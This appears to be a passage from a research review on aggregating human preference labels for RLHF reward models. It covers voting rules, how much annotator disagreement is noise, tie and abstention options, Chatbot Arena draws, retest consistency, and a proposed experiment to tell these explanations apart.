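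A defender of Borda can reply that a shared system should aim for compromise. Nobody ranks red last, while two people in five rank blue last. That is reasonable, but it does not justify letting the order depend on how often green appears.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, question how closely preference labeling resembles an election. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates to choose a winner, whereas annotators see only a few of infinitely many possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Some standards for elections, such as avoiding ties, therefore have no clear counterpart in RLHF. Others, such as respect for unanimity, need new definitions that cover unseen responses and people. They also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes public input unworkable, because the conditions a voting method should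 meet depend on the decision being made.

The need to generalise can also make a reward model violate unanimity, which Borda scores always respect. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the text cannot reproduce the Borda ranking in general. Halpern and colleagues prove that such a model can rank b above a even if every annotator prefers a. All pairs share the same parameters, so a good fit on many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one.

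Another defence holds that the conflict with majority rule rarely arises in practice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority is then presumably just that evaluator's choice, which is weak evidence of what the wider population prefers. The same paper cites a result by Liu and colleagues that majority cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That must depend on further assumptions, such as a large number of responses, because when many people rank just three options at random, majorities form a cycle only about 9% of the time.

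Many developers instead take the majority vote on each pair before training, which in the ideal case ranks responses by how many others they beat. Blue then comes first, but a 60/40 vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a reward, limits how far average reward can fall below the best possible. Suppose annotators' rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they choose a over b with probability σ(η(r(a) - r(b))). When η is large, choices clearly reveal the order of rewards but little about their size. Halpern and colleagues report that any method that uses one comparison per annotator can then, in the worst case, produce a policy whose average reward is lower than the best possible by a factor of about η/2. Nash learning achieves this limit. For Bradley-Terry training without a penalty for divergence, the worst-case factor is at least about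 η and could grow as fast as η². Much of the possible loss therefore comes from the labels, and a better voting rule cannot remove it.

### How much disagreement is error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, but left out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Annotators were divided on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

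Recording errors alone could produce disagreement rates like these. If everyone had the same firm preference but recorded the wrong answer 10% of the time, four annotators would disagree on 1 - 0.9⁴ - 0.1⁴ = 34% of pairs, and three would disagree on 27%. Only 5% of the four-person votes would split two against two, so the frequency of even splits would be a better test of whether errors explain the disagreement.

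To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them into ten categories by cause. The table shows the most common categories. A pair can belong to several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
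| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They found that factors such as complexity, length and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it may appear from the table. "Errors" here means false or broken content in a response, which annotators can miss or judge differently, and the table has no category for annotators' own mistakes. If someone chooses carelessly between two responses and one is much longer, a reader looking for causes will probably attribute the disagreement to length.

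The samples were also small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more. They agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The percentages could easily be off by ten points.

Disagreement that varies with annotators' backgrounds or beliefs is better evidence against slips, because random mistakes should not depend on either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites the DICES dataset, in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement about safety. It also reports its own study of mental-health conversations, and attributes the disagreement between experts to their different professional frameworks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the annotators' demographic make-up changed how the trained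 model behaved. These findings show that some disagreement reflects real differences between annotators, but they do not measure how much of the rest is error.

Reward models' scores largely fail to reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5, after combining each pair's labels into one. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average gap between the model's scores for the two responses was 1.57. The gap was almost as large, 1.34, on the most divided pairs, where annotators had significant preferences on both sides. It was 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie.

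Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. It improved the detection of divided pairs by 0.16 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise trains models to predict a mean and a standard deviation, using four datasets with several labels per pair. A developer could use a wide spread as a warning that a single reward is misleading. But a spread fitted to pooled labels can come from differences between people or from each person's own uncertainty, so a developer can't tell from it whether to train separate models for different groups.

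## Annotation forms, repeated labels and what they reveal

The annotation form affects what a developer can learn from repeated questions and abstentions, because annotators with different reasons may have to give the same answer.

### Answer forms in current use

In a forced choice, an annotator must pick a or b even if she finds them equally good, cannot rank them, notices no difference, rejects both or has not read them. Most other forms add one answer, such as a tie. The annotators for *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot responses, could choose A, B or a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. An annotator who cannot rank two very different responses has no truthful answer on such a scale.

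Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better response. Users who are unsure can press "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The second button lets users reject both responses, but a user who finds both bad and one worse could truthfully either press it or vote for the less bad response. Users can also keep chatting until they find a winner, so some who would have abstained instead vote on a longer conversation.

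*Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) gave crowdworkers a "not sure" button for when they could not decide which of two images looked more like a third. Earlier work on image compression had found that this option reduced stress and fatigue. However, the button does not suit someone who is sure that two options are equal.

| Form | Reasons it merges | Reason it leaves without an answer |
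|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | all five | all except a preference |
| "Tie" or "about the same" | equally good, no visible difference, equally bad | cannot rank them |
| "Tie" and "both are bad" | equally good and no visible difference, under "tie" | cannot rank them |
| "Not sure" | cannot rank them, no visible difference | equally good, both bad |
| "Equal" and "cannot decide" | equally good, no visible difference and equally bad, under "equal" | both bad, but one worse |

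None of these forms includes the option "I did not read them". An annotator who wants to save effort will press whichever button is quickest.

### Draws in arena votes

Rating systems for language models usually treat a draw as chess ratings do, by moving the two ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this is right on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: 106,000 about text models, 24,000 about search and 30,000 about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The researchers went through the votes in order and predicted each outcome, including draws, from the current ratings. In one version they updated the ratings after every vote, and in the other only after wins and losses.

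Ignoring the draws made the predictions slightly better. The average relative gain was 3.0% for the Elo system used in chess and 1.1% for Bradley-Terry ratings. On the search votes, for example, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. We would expect such a result under Davidson's model of ties, where counting a tie as half a win shrinks the estimated gaps but discarding ties does not.

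Draws were hardly more common between closely rated models. The risk ratio for a draw stayed near 1, meaning no difference, except among the largest tenth of rating differences, where it was 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly do not indicate equal ability. But Davidson's model also predicts only a weak relationship. With ν = 1, increasing the rating difference from 0 to 1, or about 174 Elo points, lowers the draw rate from 33% to 31%, a ratio of 0.92. A rating is also an average over many prompts, and two equally rated models can write very different responses to any one of them.

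The type of question mattered more. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries scored 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those scored 0 for subjectivity. Both models probably answer such questions correctly, so the responses are equally good even if the models are not. However, Tang and colleagues treat draws as a single category. If that category includes "both are bad" votes, which are presumably most common on hard queries, the analysis could miss a second group of draws with a different cause.

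### The same person asked again

In the memory study's three-day retest, people repeated 68.0% of their preferences overall, 73.9% of the strong ones and 58.6% of the slight ones. The gap of about 15 percentage points has a standard error of 11, even before allowing for the small number of people, so it is weak evidence that stronger preferences are more stable. The overall figure is probably too high for the study as a whole, because strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated comparisons but only 43% of all retained preferences. Weighting the two rates by their shares of all retained preferences gives 65%.

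If all comparisons of the same strength had the same choice probability, these rates would correspond to probabilities for the favoured response of 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better". With a logistic link, the utility gaps would be 1.7 and 0.9, the first roughly twice the second.

The researchers note that their reward model's accuracy of 72.8% approaches the retest rate of 73.9%. A model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate, because noise affects both answers when a person is compared with herself but only one when a model predicts her answer. If she chose the favoured response with probability 0.85, a model that always picked that response would be right 85% of the time.

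How strongly annotators say they prefer an answer need not match how consistently they choose it. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a theoretical model of choice between two options, that the randomness of people's choices and their confidence in being correct are in general unrelated. The two agree under extra conditions, which hold in familiar cases such as the logit. A developer who wants to treat "much" and "slightly" as measures of the utility gap therefore has to check them against repeated answers.

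Unstable comparisons are also hard to predict. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeatedly asked people to choose between patients who differed in several features. The researchers found no compelling evidence that answers were less stable when the patients differed in more features. In one of their two studies, answers were less stable with three differences than with four.

People can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, but agreement between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity judgments.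 One point is also a lenient threshold for consistency, since on the memory study's scale it separates "slightly better" from "about the same".

A reproducible average is not evidence that individual annotators answer consistently. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its labels into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. A large pool of people who each choose option a with probability 0.6 would also produce nearly the same vote in every half, even though each person would repeat their answer only 52% of the time.

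### What dropping slight preferences does

Leaving out slight preferences, as the memory study did, changes the link function a developer would estimate from the remaining labels. Suppose annotators perceive the utility gap with logistic noise and answer "much better" only when the perceived gap exceeds a threshold. Keeping only those answers is equivalent to the Rao-Kupper model with a high threshold, where ties and slight preferences both count as abstentions.

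The study kept 291 of 821 judgments, or 35%. A threshold of θ = 5 gives a similar rate, since annotators would answer "much better" on 33% of pairs with no gap and 42% of pairs with a gap of 1. Among those answers, the better response wins 84% of the time when the gap is 1, compared with 73% in a forced choice. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would estimate a gap of 1 as 1.64 and a gap of 2 as 3.12. The estimated link function is too steep because the developer has removed the answers people were least sure of.

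Dropping these answers preserves the order of the two responses, so it does less harm if a developer only wants to rank them. But it gives more influence to annotators who use the strong answers freely, and none to someone who always answers "slightly better". A model with two thresholds, one for a slight preference and one for a strong preference, could use all 821 judgments and would recover the correct gap if its noise assumptions hold.

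One argument for dropping slight preferences is that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. This nearly destroyed the reward model's signal when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when they were on the clearest pairs. However, the experiment reversed every label on the closest pairs, whereas an annotator who wavers without bias at worst chooses at random.

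### Answers without a settled view

An annotator who wavers between two responses may have a weak preference or none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out which before they combine labels. They start from survey research by Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call answers with no opinion behind them "non-attitudes". People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

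Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish among non-attitudes, preferences that people construct on the spot, measurement failures such as a misread task, and genuine preferences. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fixing faulty tasks.

Their evidence comes from two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, sometimes rating the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role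 model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often people lack a preference. The classification also relies partly on the content. A reversal counts as a non-attitude if the text gives no plausible basis for a preference, so the finding that all reversals on generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from the definition. A person may also use a 100-point scale differently from day to day while always preferring the same response in a direct comparison.

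In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that they judged equivalent. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request with much the same aim.

Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so label noise was related to how harmful annotators judged the prompts to be. Part of that difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts do not show that the remaining annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether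 such filtering would improve a reward model.

Under random utility, varied answers are still informative, because a person who chooses option a in 75% of contexts has a weak preference of a measurable size. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but object that a random utility model cannot distinguish these from non-attitudes or from reactions to wording and order. Models with separate noise parameters for each annotator or item could absorb the inconsistency, but only if the data contain repeated labels or varied wordings from which to estimate those parameters. With one label per pair, the estimates would depend on assumptions.

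Ghafouri and colleagues report that people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varied with wording and content. Inattention, the simplest objection, is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, though a person can pass a check and still rate a greeting carelessly.

In Wu's study, 50 participants chose between two chatbot responses and then explained their choice on a second page. In four trials per participant, that page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

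This suggests that many participants had no firm view of the two responses, but they may also have trusted the page or forgotten which response they had chosen. They could not see the responses side by side when they gave their reasons, and some of their explanations still matched the original choice. They were not asked to choose again, so the experiment does not show how many would have reversed their preference.

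### What neutral answers change

In a study of 24 language models, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that adding neutral answers can change the measured preferences. The models first stated which of two values should take priority, with pairs drawn from 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness. They then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action supported certain values. The researchers ranked the values once from the stated priorities and once from the choices, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

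When the models had to pick a side in both the priority questions and the dilemmas, the agreement varied widely between models. It rose when they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the priority questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation increased from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the neutral answers filtering out weak priorities. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

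That fall does not show that the models' choices contradicted their stated values. The researchers excluded neutral answers from both rankings, so models that rarely chose were ranked on little data. Each model also always gave its most likely answer, so a slight leaning and a firm preference produced the same response.

The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about priorities. People were neutral in 18% of the memory study's judgments and in 30% to 40% of arena votes. The questions were very different, but these figures are no reason to assume that human annotators would abstain as often as these models, or for the same reasons.

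Neutral answers can be useful data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes conflict, where strong priorities favour opposite options, from indifference, where no priority favours either. A person may be conflicted over whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifferent between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Letting simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even if they did not say whether they were conflicted or indifferent. Each of these people's priorities concerned one known feature, so the saving may be smaller for comparisons of texts.

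### A design that separates the explanations

A developer could combine these methods in an experiment with ten prompts and 200 annotators. Each prompt needs five responses: a, b, c, a slightly improved copy of a called a⁺, and a plainly broken response. The improvement should be noticeable but leave the length unchanged, for example by correcting a mistake. The prompts should be ones where a won about 60% of the votes against b in earlier labeling. Some of those earlier splits will have been due to chance, so the developer needs to collect new labels for the experiment.

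Half the annotators, assigned at random, must choose one of the two responses. The others can also answer "equally good", "cannot decide" or "both unacceptable". Everyone compares a with b, b with c, a with c, a⁺ with a, a⁺ with b, and a with the broken response. A few days later they compare a with b again, with the positions reversed. Each person makes 70 judgments, for a total of 14,000. That is not much more than the 12,500 pairwise labels in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 for each of 500 response pairs.

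With 25 labels, a 60% share is only one standard error from an even split. With the 100 forced choices in this design, it is two standard errors away, but if the true share is 60%, the observed share would be at least that far above even only about half the time. The developer would need about 200 labels to detect a true share of 60% four times out of five.

The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for the whole 60/40 vote. For a small shared gap, the table assumes annotators prefer a⁺ to a in 90% of comparisons.

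| Explanation | Same answer twice | a over broken response | a⁺ over b | Abstentions if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared gap | 52% | nearly 100% | 93% | some |
| Slips on 40% of answers | 52% | 60% | 60% | few |
| Two groups with firm views | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 60% | few |
| No settled preference | 52% | nearly 100% | about 60% | many |

Real votes will mix these causes. For example, if half the annotators had firm views and the other half picked one option with probability 0.6 on each vote, 76% would repeat their answer. The third column assumes a strong utility model. If a⁺ wins easily against a but not against b, a and a⁺ may be easy to compare because they are so similar, which a moderate utility model allows.

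The comparisons among a, b and c also test whether each annotator is consistent. Annotators with firm rankings produce no cycles. If they choose at random, about 25 in 100 will produce one, and if they share the same small utility differences, with choice probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, about 22 will. The same votes test strong transitivity only roughly, because the difference between two vote shares has a standard error of about 7 points. A violation on one prompt therefore has to be around 14 points to be distinguishable from noise.

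In the group that can abstain, comparing a⁺ with b tests whether people use the separate buttons as intended. Those who called a and b "equally good" should now choose a⁺, while those who answered "cannot decide" may abstain again.

Random assignment also shows how abstainers would have voted if forced to choose. Suppose that 60% of the free group choose a, 10% choose b and 30% abstain. If the abstainers would have voted like everyone else, a should win 86% of the forced choices. If they would have tossed a coin, a should win 75%. About 130 people in each group are enough to separate these predictions at two standard errors. With shares of 42%, 28% and 30%, the predictions are 60% and 57%, and the developer would need about 2,600 people in each group. The test therefore works best on lopsided pairs with many abstentions.

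Two groups with firm views may disagree about what the question means rather than about the responses. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. The developer would have to ask the annotators how they understood the word, or give both groups a more precise instruction and see whether they still disagree.
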